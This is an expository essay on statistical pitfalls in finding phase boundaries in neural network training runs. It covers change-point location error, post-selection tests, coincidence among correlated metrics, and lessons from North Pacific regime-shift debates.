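An SLDS approximates nonlinear dynamics by switching among linear regimes, as *Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling* (2018) explains. It can therefore also find several states in a system that follows a single fixed nonlinear rule.

For example, the 20-interval sigmoid follows one rule throughout, growing at a rate proportional to both its height and its distance from the top. Near the bottom, its height grows by about 25% per checkpoint, and near the top, the remaining gap shrinks by about 20% per checkpoint. An rSLDS with one hidden variable would need two states to represent these patterns, with a switch about halfway up. Every seed that followed the curve would switch at the same height, so the boundary would look highly reproducible.

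Linderman and colleagues applied the rSLDS to a less artificial case, the Lorenz system, a set of three smooth equations with chaotic behaviour. Its path circles one region for a while, then crosses to another. The rSLDS divided this path into two states, each with simple rotations, and correctly inferred the time of a crossing that fell within a stretch of missing data. The two states describe the path well, although the equations contain no discrete states.

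*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) points out that if position alone determines the discrete state, an rSLDS without noise is a single piecewise linear function of the continuous variables. The discrete state then only labels the region the system is in, so it is not evidence of a separate mechanism, however well the model predicts.

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) uses a switching model to analyse how recurrent networks compute, rather than how their weights change during training. Hu and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues, and Elgaar and Amiri all built their training maps with ordinary HMMs.

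The 14M *PolyPythias* would be a good place to start, because their last three boundaries are almost evenly spaced. A researcher could scale the metrics over all seeds and checkpoints together and fit a model with one boundary near step 5,000, followed by a single phase in which the metrics drift. If this model predicted held-out seeds as well as the five-state HMM, the three later boundaries would be unnecessary. If it did clearly worse, the drift might still be smooth but curved, so the researcher could try a curved drift before adding any boundaries.

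## How precisely a boundary can be located

The 14M *PolyPythias* move from state 2 to state 3 at step 72,000 on average, with a spread of 2,200 steps between seeds. That spread measures only how much the boundary varies from run to run. It is not a margin of error for the boundary's location within any one run, and it doesn't show whether the boundary exists.

One of the three uncertainties can be small while another is large. If runs share a steady drift, their estimated boundaries can have a small spread even though no true boundary exists. Location errors also inflate the spread. If each run's estimated boundary has an error of 1.5 checkpoints, a spread of 2.2 checkpoints means the true boundaries vary by only √(2.2² − 1.5²) ≈ 1.6 checkpoints.

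### Probabilities for each position

The Viterbi path puts each boundary at a definite checkpoint, but a fitted HMM also gives a probability for every other position. In the earlier example with four checkpoints, the best path switches after checkpoint 3 and has 58% of the probability. A single switch after checkpoint 1 has 21%, and one after checkpoint 2 has 8%. Paths that never switch have another 10%, and paths that switch more than once have the rest. A change of state somewhere is therefore 90% probable, but the reported position is only a little more likely than not.

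These probabilities treat the fitted means, covariances and transition rates as exact, and autocorrelation makes them more concentrated than they should be.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) can give a precise location for a boundary that doesn't exist. Suppose an HMM divides a noiseless ramp over 154 checkpoints into five states of about 31 checkpoints each. A checkpoint halfway between two state means fits both states equally well, but a checkpoint only a few steps later fits one of them much better. The model would therefore place each boundary within about three checkpoints with 95% probability.

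### Larger jumps, smaller errors

When there is a real jump, its size determines how precisely we can locate it. Suppose a metric jumps by Δ and has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Placing the boundary k checkpoints too late puts k values in the wrong segment, which raises the squared error by kΔ² on average. The noise gives this increase a standard deviation of 2Δσ√k. If the jump equals σ and the boundary is four checkpoints late, the mean and standard deviation of the increase are both 4σ², so the wrong position fits better than the right one 16% of the time.

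The average increase grows faster with k than its standard deviation does, and the two are equal when k = 4(σ/Δ)². The typical error is therefore proportional to (σ/Δ)², so halving the jump roughly quadruples the error. The table assumes long segments on both sides of the jump and known levels before and after it.

| Jump, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance that the best boundary is exactly right | Range that contains 95% of errors |
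|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | ±44 checkpoints |
| 1 | 28% | ±11 checkpoints |
| 2 | 64% | ±3 checkpoints |
| 4 | 95% | 0 |

For a jump of half a standard deviation, the range of plausible locations for the boundary covers more than half of a 154-checkpoint run. With a long stretch of checkpoints on either side, it may still be possible to detect that the mean shifted, but when it shifted remains almost unknown.

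Joint segmentation locates a boundary much more precisely if the noise in the metrics is independent, because the squared jumps add up. Fourteen such metrics that each jump by 0.5 at the same checkpoint locate the boundary as well as one metric that jumps by 1.87, and the range falls from ±44 checkpoints with one metric to ±3 with all 14. The range is ±24 if every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.5, and it stays at ±44 if the 14 are copies of one another.

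This precision depends on all 14 metrics changing at the same checkpoint. If half change at checkpoint 60 and half at checkpoint 70, a model with one shared boundary still gives a single estimate, with a narrow range that describes neither change.

### Confidence sets for all boundaries at once

A run usually has several possible boundaries, and their number is uncertain too. Frick, Munk and Sieling (2013), in *Multiscale Change-Point Inference*, developed a method called SMUCE (simultaneous multiscale change-point estimator) that deals with number and location together. It starts from a candidate step function and checks every interval on which that function is constant. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as *Multiple Change-point Detection* (2015) writes it out, an interval of m checkpoints passes if

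√m × |mean of the interval − level of the step| − √(2 ln(en/m)) ≤ q,

where n is the number of checkpoints, e is 2.718 and q is a threshold. The second term makes allowance for the number of intervals, since a run contains many more short intervals than long ones. With 154 checkpoints, it is 2.98 for an interval of five and 1.84 for an interval of 77.

SMUCE then finds the smallest number of boundaries that allows a step function to pass everywhere. All passing step functions with that many boundaries form the confidence set, and the confidence interval for each boundary runs from its earliest to its latest position in the set.

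For a jump of one σ and q = 1, moving the boundary by 14 checkpoints makes the misplaced stretch fail the test on average. For a jump of two σ, five checkpoints are enough. These intervals are somewhat wider than the ranges in the table because they hold for all boundaries at once and don't require the levels to be known.

The threshold q controls the probability of reporting too many boundaries. Frick and colleagues also bound the probability of reporting too few. That bound depends on the number of checkpoints in the shortest segment times the square of the smallest jump, so a phase with half the jump has to last four times as long to be as easy to detect. They also prove that the location error, as a fraction of the run, shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checkpoints. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would therefore locate a boundary nearly ten times as precisely,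 as long as the noise at neighbouring checkpoints remained independent.

SMUCE is conservative, and Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) argue in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* that it can lose power when a series has many hard-to-detect changes. A version of SMUCE in *Heterogeneous Change Point Inference* (2015) allows the noise level to differ between segments, which would suit metrics that fluctuate more early in training. In an example with 1,000 observations and ten changes, this version missed one change when the permitted error rate was 10%, but covered all ten at rates between 15% and 99%.

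The guarantee against too many boundaries also assumes that the metric follows a step function. It doesn't apply to a metric that changes gradually, because such a metric has no true number of steps to overestimate.

### Testing a boundary found in the same data

A simpler way to check a boundary is to compare the metric's mean before and after it. But an ordinary z-test is invalid if the same data were used to find the boundary, because the search has already picked the position where the difference looks largest. Statisticians call this reuse of the data double dipping. In 154 independent checkpoints with no change, the largest difference passes the usual 5% threshold roughly 60% of the time.

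Jewell and colleagues correct the test to account for the search. They hold everything else about the data fixed, vary only the size of the difference, and find the sizes for which the algorithm would still have chosen that boundary. The p-value is then the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, given that it is among those sizes. Their method covers binary segmentation and the penalised segmentation that PELT solves.

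Suppose, as a simplification, that the search keeps a boundary whenever its z-score exceeds √10 = 3.16, which corresponds to a BIC penalty of 10. A z-score of 3.3 has an ordinary p-value of 0.001. But 62% of the chance boundaries that pass the penalty also reach 3.3, so the p-value corrected for this selection is 0.62. A z-score of 5 remains convincing, with a corrected p-value of 0.0004. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) gives an example with 100 points and one real change, in which the search returns two boundaries. After the correction, only the real one has a small p-value.

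The correction can reduce power. Earlier versions considered only data sets that would have given the same full set of boundaries, in the same order and with the same directions of change. Jewell and colleagues dropped the requirements on order and direction, and in one simulated series this identified five more real changes without adding false ones. *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (2023) relaxes the requirements further.

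Another useful choice is to test for a change within a preset distance of the boundary instead of exactly at it. According to Jewell and colleagues, tests of an exact position have almost no power for modest changes because the position is so uncertain. Based on the table, a distance of about 11 checkpoints seems suitable for a jump of one σ.

If a run has several boundaries, the p-values also need a correction for the number of tests. *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (2018) suggests multiplying each p-value by the number of boundaries found. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) extends post-selection inference to metrics whose variance changes while their mean stays the same, and *TUNE* (2024) offers a version for any detection algorithm. Most of these methods are designed for a single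 series with independent Gaussian noise, so they don't transfer directly to 14 autocorrelated metrics.

An easier option for researchers with several seeds is to find the boundary in half of the runs and test it in the other half. This avoids double dipping with any number of metrics, as long as the runs change at roughly the same time. But neither approach protects against drift, because when a metric rises steadily, its mean is higher after any boundary than before it.

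### What the checkpoint grid allows

Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely any transition can be dated. For example, the first transition of the 160M *PolyPythias* has a reported spread of zero, but the actual transitions could still differ by several hundred steps.

The checkpoint grid also limits where a boundary can be placed. *The Ignition Index* required every segment to contain at least three of the 19 checkpoints, and the last three are at steps 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. PELT therefore could not have placed a boundary after step 32,000, in the last 78% of the training run.

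The boundary that PELT did find, at step 256 in the 410M model, is less secure than the rise in the mean from 39.6 to 66.0 suggests. The index is the steepness of a fitted curve, which the fitting procedure caps at 300. The value at step 1,000 is close to that cap, and *The Ignition Index* describes it as a likely fitting artefact. From step 4,000 the index was mostly between 10 and 30. The later segment has only ten checkpoints, so removing the value at step 1,000 lowers its mean to about 40, the same as before the boundary.

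In the 1.4B model, the index stayed between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and fell to nearly zero by step 4,000. This looks like a larger change than the one in the 410M model, yet PELT found no boundary. Whether PELT reports a boundary in such an erratic series depends on the penalty and the noise estimate, so the difference between the two models' results may be weak evidence about their training.

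### Refitting under other choices

Formulas for location error treat the choice of model, metrics and checkpoints as fixed. To find out how much a boundary depends on those choices, researchers have to change them and refit.

| Change | Procedure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New random starts | Fit the HMM from at least 20 starting guesses and compare the best solutions | A solution that is only a local maximum |
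| Metrics dropped or added | Leave out each metric in turn, then whole groups such as the singular-value metrics | A boundary that comes from one metric or a set of near-copies |
| Another standardisation | Scale within each run, then over all runs and checkpoints together | A boundary that the scaling created |
| Linear or logarithmic time | Use checkpoints evenly spaced in steps, then in the logarithm of the step | Drift that the model cuts according to checkpoint density |
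| Fewer checkpoints | Keep every second checkpoint, then remove suspicious ones singly | A boundary that depends on one extreme value |
| Seeds resampled | Draw whole runs at random with replacement, refit, and repeat a few hundred times | A boundary or fork that depends on one or two runs |

Changing the time scale is a particularly good test for drift. Suppose a metric rises in a straight line from step 1,000 to step 143,000 and we fit one boundary. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the best position is step 72,000. With checkpoints evenly spaced in the logarithm of the step, it is near step 51,000. An abrupt jump at step 72,000 would be located there with either spacing, to within the gap between neighboring checkpoints.

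Resampling, like holding out data, should use whole runs instead of scattered checkpoints. It would quickly show that the fork in the sparse parities map depends on a single run, the only one of 40 that took the fast route. A random draw of 40 runs with replacement leaves that run out 36% of the time, and the fork then disappears. In modular addition, only 1.5% of draws would leave out all four of the slow runs through state 5, so that fork doesn't depend on a single seed.

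Comparing the refitted models requires a score. For boundaries, we can pair off those that lie within a set tolerance of each other and calculate

agreement = 2 × (number of pairs) / (boundaries in the first fit + boundaries in the second).

Suppose one fit has boundaries at steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, and another at 5,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 109,000. With a tolerance of three checkpoints, or 3,000 steps, three boundaries match and the score is 6/8 = 0.75. In a run with 154 checkpoints, a boundary placed at a random checkpoint would have about an 18% chance of matching one of four boundaries at this tolerance. That chance rises with the tolerance, so a wide tolerance can make even unrelated fits seem to agree.

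For state labels, the adjusted Rand index is suitable because it ignores the arbitrary numbering of states. It considers all pairs of checkpoints and counts those that share a state in both fits:

index = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum possible − number expected by chance).

The maximum is the average of the two fits' counts of pairs placed in the same phase. An index of 1 means identical groupings, and random labels give 0 on average. However, phases are unbroken stretches of training, so any two ways of dividing a run into phases will overlap. Cutting a ramp into four equal segments and then into five gives an index of 0.57, although the two fits share no boundaries and their boundary score is 0 with a tolerance of three checkpoints. A fair baseline for the index is therefore its value for equal segments, not zero.

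Published checks of this kind are rare. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, report one for phases defined by behaviour. They trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, rewarding it for getting there quickly. In a typical training run, the mouse first moves up or left at random, then heads for the top-left corner and eats the cheese if it is on the way, and finally goes straight to the cheese. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate exactly how far the network's behaviour was from each of these strategies. They count a run as in a phase when its distance from that phase's strategy is below 15% of the maximum.

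They then varied the cutoff from 8% to 16%. The gap between the second and third phases stayed within 25% of its original length. The gap between the first and second grew by up to 43%, and stayed within 10% of its original length only for cutoffs of 12% or more. Above 16%, the method detected the second phase too early, and below 5% it found no phases. They measured these gaps in logarithmically spaced checkpoints, so the percentages don't translate directly into training steps. The estimated timing of a phase therefore depends on the cutoff, even when researchers know exactly what the phase means.

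The same experiments show that a boundary can exist in some runs and not in others. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 seeds at each of 12 settings. At two settings every run skipped the corner-seeking phase, and at a third setting only some runs did. An average start time for that phase would hide the fact that some runs never entered it.

### Alarms on runs with a known onset

The most direct way to measure location error is to use runs where other evidence shows when the change happened. Kakati's image networks provide such a test. Three signals tied for the best result, each raising timely alarms in 9 of 26 declines. Among 13 runs without a decline, SIGReg, a part of the training loss, raised two false alarms, while one of the other signals raised five and the other raised six or seven.

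Kakati saved a checkpoint only every ten epochs after epoch 20, so the ten-epoch window for a timely alarm covered one checkpoint on either side of the onset. An alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely 11% of the time in a 300-epoch run and 23% of the time in a run cut off at 150 epochs, so random alarms would have caught about three to six of the 26 declines. Picking the best combination with hindsight also makes the result look better than it is. The onset dates are estimates too, from a rule that Kakati settled on after inspecting most of the runs.

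The detectors were not the main problem, since even a simple one can date the change well from a single signal if that signal responds to the change. Kakati first computed one signal, LiDAR, in a way that mistakenly used knowledge of how the pictures were generated. In a later check with three versions of this signal, two of the detectors caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm. That knowledge isn't available in a real training run.

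In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested an alarm for grokking in modular addition. They recorded the probabilities that the network assigned to the correct answers for 100 fixed training examples and summarised them by 19 quantiles. Within each window of training, they fitted a linear rule to how the quantiles changed. The alarm goes off when the rule's error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

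On new seeds, the alarm preceded grokking in four of five runs, by a median of 1,068 steps. It also sounded in six of the 12 runs that did not grok, so most of the early warnings were false. With so few runs, the 95% interval is 28% to 99.5% for the detection rate and 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate. On another set of seeds, with five grokking runs and 11 others, the same rule produced no alarms. Results on one set of seeds can therefore be a poor predictor of results on another, even for the same task and network.

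Window length also affects the date. In runs with the weight-decay setting that produced grokking, the error peaked at step 4,062 on average with windows of 250 steps, at 4,374 with windows of 500 and at 4,249 with windows of 1,000. Test accuracy passed 99% at step 3,387 on average, well before all three peaks, so only the earlier rise in the error can serve as a warning.

A metric can show very well whether a run changes without helping to find when, as Wang and colleagues also found when they compared their signal with the total weight norm. The maximum norm of a run separated grokking runs from the others almost perfectly, ranking a random grokking run above a random other run 98% of the time. The maximum of the linear rule's error did so 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They then set thresholds for alarms during training, allowing both signals the same rate of false alarms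 on earlier seeds. With these thresholds, the error gave advance warning in three of four grokking runs and the norm in none.

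## Chance and shared causes behind simultaneous changes

Researchers sometimes conclude that a network has reorganised itself when several metrics change at about the same checkpoint. Noah Hong and Tao Hong argue this way in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The losses changed smoothly, but several other metrics bent sharply between epochs 230 and 250 in all five seeds. Hong and Hong call these metrics independent and conclude that the bends are not an artefact of any one metric, because they fall in the same narrow window.

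This reasoning works if the metrics are independent and if chance and outside causes seldom make them change together. Training metrics may violate either condition.

### Several metrics from one text sample

At each checkpoint, Hong and Hong had the model write 30,000 characters and split the result into words. They counted a word as correct if it appears in the training text. Three of their metrics are the number of distinct correct words, the number of distinct incorrect words, and the average length of the correct words. That average rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters.

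Four more metrics describe how evenly the correct and incorrect words are spread through the text. Hong and Hong cut the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. They divided the variance of these counts by their mean to get the index of dispersion, which is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the standard model of rare independent events, and lower if the counts are more regular. They also calculated the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution. They then calculated both metrics for incorrect words.

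The index for correct words began near 1 and ended below it, while the index for incorrect words did the opposite. Hong and Hong interpret this "dispersion flip" as a change from scattered to regular use of real words. But every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts add up to 21 and have the same variance. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the index is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 10% to 90%, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The KL divergence rises from about 0.003 to 0.75 for correct words and falls by the same amount for incorrect ones. A rising share of correct words can therefore produce the flip in all four metrics by itself, even if the model places its words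 at random.

A steadily rising share doesn't explain why the index for correct words briefly returned to about 1 during the transition, while the KL divergence peaked. Temporary clustering of correct words could raise the index, but it would also raise the index for incorrect words, because the two counts have the same variance. The way the text was generated may also have contributed. Hong and Hong describe the generation as greedy, so the model always picks the most probable next character. Greedy text tends to fall into loops, and a switch from one loop to another would change every metric at once.

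The dates also span a wider range than "230 to 250". The number of different correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400. Elsewhere, the paper places step 300 before the transition and the simultaneous bends at step 350.

The model clearly learned to spell during this period, perhaps quickly. Better spelling changes all seven metrics, so their simultaneous change is little evidence that anything else happened.

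### Coincidences among independent metrics

Even metrics that have nothing to do with one another will sometimes change together. Take 14 independent metrics over 154 checkpoints, each with four change points at random positions, and divide the run into 31 windows of about five checkpoints. The chance that a given metric changes in a given window is

1 − (30/31)⁴ = 0.123.

On average, 1.7 of the 14 metrics change in each window. If the metrics change independently, the binomial distribution gives a 2.2% probability that five or more change in the same window. Over the 31 windows in a run, the probability that this happens at least once is about 1 − 0.978³¹, or 49%.

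| Metrics that change in the busiest window | 14 independent metrics | Seven pairs of identical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 93% | Over 99% |
| 5 or more | 49% | 75% |
| 6 or more | 12% | 75% |
| 7 or more | 2% | 17% |

Seven simultaneous changes would be surprising among independent metrics but not among seven pairs of copies.

The position and width of the window matter as much as the number of metrics. If the window can start at any checkpoint, the chance of finding five changes together rises from a half to roughly three-quarters. With windows of ten checkpoints, it is 98%. A researcher who decides what counts as "the same time" after looking at the curves is effectively choosing the window that gives the best agreement.

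More change points per metric also make coincidences more common. If autocorrelation adds two false change points to each metric, for a total of six, the chance of five changes in one five-checkpoint window rises from 49% to 94%. Separate errors in each metric can therefore look like a joint event.

Agreement can still be informative. In simulations of climate records, Menne and Williams (2005) found that counting a change only when more than one statistical test reported it removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct detections. The agreement was informative because they measured how often the tests agreed in series without a change.

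### Counting metrics that depend on each other

The 14 weight metrics of Hu and colleagues are partly tied together by algebra. For a matrix with N weights,

(L2 norm)² = N × (variance of the weights + mean²).

The mean weight is usually tiny compared with a typical weight, so the variance is nearly proportional to the squared L2 norm. If the norm falls by 10%, the variance falls by about 19%. The squared L2 norm also equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the norm and the mean singular value together determine the variance of the singular values. Two of the 14 metrics are ratios of others. For a single weight matrix, at most ten of the 14 can vary independently. Averaging over layers weakens these dependencies but doesn't remove them.

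A common cause can also change metrics that no formula connects. If all weights and biases shrink by a tenth, 12 of the 14 metrics change, all but the two ratios. Wang and colleagues note in their study of how predictable weight changes are that weight decay doesn't apply to the biases in the Pythia models, so there weight decay would directly change nine of the 14.

Wang and colleagues also found two sets of biases in the 70M Pythia model that are bit-for-bit identical at every released checkpoint. Both sets receive the same update at every step because of the way the model adds up the outputs of its layers. If recorded as two metrics, they would agree perfectly throughout training, so Wang and colleagues count them once.

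A correlation matrix gives a rough effective number of metrics. If r(i, j) is the correlation between metrics i and j, and p is the number of metrics, then

effective number = p² / (sum of r(i, j)² over all i and j),

where the sum includes each metric's correlation of 1 with itself. For 14 uncorrelated metrics the result is 196/14 = 14, and for 14 copies it is 196/196 = 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 3.3. A more realistic example might have nine size-related metrics with correlations of 0.9, three bias metrics with correlations of 0.5, and two ratios unrelated to anything else. The effective number is then 2.7.

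The correlation between two metrics depends on whether we compute it from their values or from their changes between checkpoints. Two metrics that both rise in a straight line have values with a correlation near 1, even if their noise is unrelated, but their changes may have a correlation near 0. The changes are more relevant for abrupt jumps, while the values are more relevant for boundaries that a constant-mean model places within a steady drift, because metrics with the same drift get the same boundaries. Researchers who don't know which kind of boundary they have should report both correlations. Neither replaces a simulation, because a single number can't describe which metrics move together.

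### Regime shifts in the North Pacific

Oceanographers had a similar dispute about "regime shifts", in which the climate or ecosystem of an ocean seems to move abruptly from one lasting condition to another. The best-known example occurred in the North Pacific in the winter of 1976–77 and is visible in the Pacific Decadal Oscillation (PDO), an index of the main pattern of sea surface temperature there. Researchers had also combined many climate and biological records into a composite that appeared to show such shifts.

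Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, applied the composite procedure to random series that were independent of one another and had the same mix of slow and fast variation as the PDO. The series were red noise, which can stay high or low for long stretches, and their statistical properties never changed. The procedure was still likely to find regime shifts in them. Rudnick and Davis conclude that detecting a shift this way is not evidence of two stable ocean states or of any other meaningful regime shift.

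A simplified composite shows how this can happen. An analyst picks a date, compares the average of each record before and after it, inverts every record that fell, and then averages them all. With 100 records that contain no shift, the differences average zero before the inversion. Afterwards they are all positive and average 0.8 of their original standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.06. The composite therefore rises by 13 standard errors whichever date the analyst picked, and it would still rise by five with 14 records.

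Red noise also makes the false step larger. With 20 values on each side of the date and no autocorrelation, the composite rises by 0.25 of a record's standard deviation. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, it rises by 0.70, enough to look like a real change of level. Training studies rarely turn curves upside down, but counting a rise in one metric and a fall in another as support for the same transition is similar if neither direction was predicted beforehand.

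Training metrics are likely to behave like red noise because a network's weights add up the random effects of thousands of batches. The ocean behaves like red noise for the same reason. Rodionov's *The Problem of Red Noise in Climate Regime Shift Detection* describes it as adding up random impulses from the weather and so varying more slowly than they do.

### Replies and a remedy

*Regime Shifts and Red Noise in the North Pacific* (Overland, Percival and Mofjeld, 2006) fitted three models to 104 years of the PDO. One switched between fixed levels and the other two were forms of red noise. The record was too short to show which was best. A later review, *North Pacific regime shifts* (Overland, Rodionov and colleagues, 2008), estimates that distinguishing them would take several hundred years of data. Rudnick and Davis's reply, *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'*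 (2006), restates their point that the composite analysis gave too many false positives, which is narrower than a claim that regimes don't exist.

Rodionov (2006), in *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection*, proposed removing the red noise before searching for shifts. If ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values, prewhitening replaces each value zₜ with

yₜ = zₜ − ρzₜ₋₁.

In pure red noise, this leaves only the new random impulse at each time, which is independent of the earlier ones.

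ρ is hard to estimate because a real shift also makes neighbouring values look correlated. In one of Rodionov's examples, independent noise with a single shift gives an estimate of 0.36, although the true value is 0. Rodionov therefore estimates ρ in many short stretches, most of which contain no shift, and takes the median. But short stretches give estimates that are too low. With a true ρ of 0.8, stretches of ten values give 0.48 on average, and a correction raises this to 0.76.

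Rodionov tested the method on simulated series of 100 values with no shift, using a test that should give a false alarm 10% of the time. With ρ = 0.8 and no prewhitening, the false-alarm rate was almost 50%. Prewhitening kept the rate close to 10% for ρ up to 0.6, but the rate rose at higher values because the estimates of ρ were still somewhat low. Many training metrics have ρ above 0.6.

Prewhitening also removes much of a real shift. For a shift of 2 standard deviations, the detection rate fell from 90% with ρ = 0 to 25% with ρ = 0.6. This happens because prewhitening multiplies the shift by 1 − ρ but the noise by the larger factor √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9, a shift of 2 standard deviations becomes one of 0.46. An abrupt jump still leaves one conspicuous value at the boundary, 4.6 standard deviations from the old level, but a change spread over 20 checkpoints does not.

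The PDO's shifts in 1948 and 1976 remained statistically significant after prewhitening, but an apparent shift in 1999 did not. The estimate of ρ was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.66, and the two older shifts would become insignificant only if ρ were at least 0.8. Rodionov concludes that the PDO is probably more than red noise. This conflicts less with Overland and colleagues than it seems to, because one of their red-noise models has a longer memory than a single ρ can describe. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, similarly argue that the statistical significance of trends in climate and river records depends critically on the kind of noise the test assumes.

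Another option is to keep the autocorrelation in the model instead of removing it first. According to Overland and colleagues, Solow and Beet did this in 2005 with 35 years of data on five groups of North Sea organisms, from phytoplankton to cod. Their model predicted all five groups from their past values and allowed the prediction rules to differ before and after a change point. Many of the records changed in the late 1980s, but the joint analysis found no unambiguous regime shift.

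### The training schedule and other shared causes

A simultaneous change far beyond what red noise would produce can still come from outside the network. Some ecologists reserve "regime shift" for a change in outside forces, such as climate or fishing, and call a change within the ecosystem a "phase transition". In training, the outside forces include the learning rate, the data and how researchers save checkpoints.

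The learning rate usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls for the rest of training. In the Pythia models, warm-up ends at step 1,430, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. All ten 160M *PolyPythias* leave their first state at step 2,000, the first checkpoint after warm-up. A shared schedule would produce a boundary at the same checkpoint in every seed, but this match doesn't prove that the schedule caused the boundary, because induction heads and other components form at around the same time.

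The spacing of checkpoints also roughly doubles at step 1,000, from 488 steps to 1,000. Every metric that changes at a constant rate per step therefore starts to change about twice as fast per checkpoint at that point. Metrics that measure change between checkpoints, such as the distance the weights have moved, jump in value.

After warm-up, changes in the learning rate can change many metrics at once. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect linguistic information in the network's internal representations, and measured the angle between the classifiers from successive checkpoints. The angle peaked around step 2,000 and then decreased until the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. Metrics computed from the weights can also change, because smaller updates reduce the random fluctuations of all the weights.

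The learning rate in the *PolyPythias* models follows a cosine curve, which falls fastest halfway through the decay, at about step 72,000. The 14M models have a boundary at step 72,000 on average. But dividing a steady drift into equal pieces also puts a boundary near that step, so the timing alone can't establish whether the boundary comes from the schedule, drift or a real reorganisation.

An unusual batch of data can also be a shared cause, because it can disturb every weight metric in a run. One such batch can't explain a boundary that all ten *PolyPythias* of one size share, because each seed has its own training sequences. If the runs differed only in their initial weights, they would all train on the same batch at the same step, and their agreement on a boundary would be misleading.

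Finally, the checkpoint itself can be wrong. In the public 1B Pythia series, the checkpoint at step 116,000 seems to come from a different run. Wang and colleagues noticed that the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other but not to those at step 116,000. All weight metrics would jump together at that checkpoint and return at the next, and an HMM might well report a brief visit to another state.

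Running more seeds can't rule out a cause that all seeds share, but changing the suspected cause can. If researchers extended warm-up to 5,000 steps and the first boundary moved with it, the schedule would be responsible for the timing. Saving a checkpoint every 500 steps throughout would test the effect of checkpoint spacing without changing training. Finding an outside cause wouldn't rule out an internal reorganisation, because a falling learning rate could trigger a real change of mechanism.

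### Building a null model

A null model generates artificial runs that resemble the real ones in everything except the effect in question. For simultaneous changes, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic before looking at the results, such as the largest number of metrics that change in any window of five checkpoints.
2. Generate 999 artificial runs.
3. Process each one exactly like the real run, with the same scaling, smoothing and method for choosing the number of boundaries.
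4. Count the artificial runs whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

Researchers can generate the artificial runs in several ways, and the p-value means something different in each case.

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated red noise | Each metric's variance and the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints | Trends, real jumps and all links between metrics |
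| Phase-randomised series | Each metric's variance and its correlations over all time lags | The timing and sharpness of jumps, and links between metrics |
| Shifted series | Each metric's jumps and their spacing | The alignment of metrics with each other and with the schedule |
| Metrics recombined across seeds | Each metric's full trajectory and everything the seeds have in common | Coordination between metrics that is specific to one run |

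**Simulated red noise** is the simplest option. After estimating ρ for each metric, a researcher generates each new value as ρ times the previous one plus a random number. Most training metrics also drift, so adding a smooth trend fitted to the real metric makes the comparison fairer. Without the trend, the test may show only that the metric isn't stationary.

**Phase randomisation** splits a series into sine waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its height, and adds the waves back together. Using different random shifts for each metric makes the metrics independent. Using the same shifts for all metrics preserves their correlations, which helps test whether nearly identical metrics that only wander at random would produce the same boundaries. The method treats the end of a series as joined to its beginning, so a drifting metric needs its trend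 removed first.

**Shifting** moves a whole metric forwards or backwards by a random number of checkpoints, and the part that runs off one end reappears at the other. This is a good test of alignment for metrics whose behaviour stays similar throughout a run. But most training metrics change fastest at the start, and shifting moves those early changes to random points in the run. The unshifted metrics then look much better aligned than the shifted ones, just because their early changes happen together. Limiting the shifts to 10 or 20 checkpoints and leaving out the first few thousand steps reduces this problem.

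**Recombining across seeds** keeps the schedule, the checkpoint spacing and the average course of training intact. A researcher builds an artificial run from, say, the L2 norm of seed 3, the trace of seed 7 and the median bias of seed 1, all at their original checkpoints. If the real runs have more simultaneous changes than the recombined ones, the metrics are coordinated beyond what their common schedule explains. Algebraically related metrics should come from the same seed, because separating them would remove simultaneous changes that are due only to the algebra. The test has no power when all seeds change at the same checkpoint, as at 160M, because the recombined runs then have as many simultaneous changes as the real ones.

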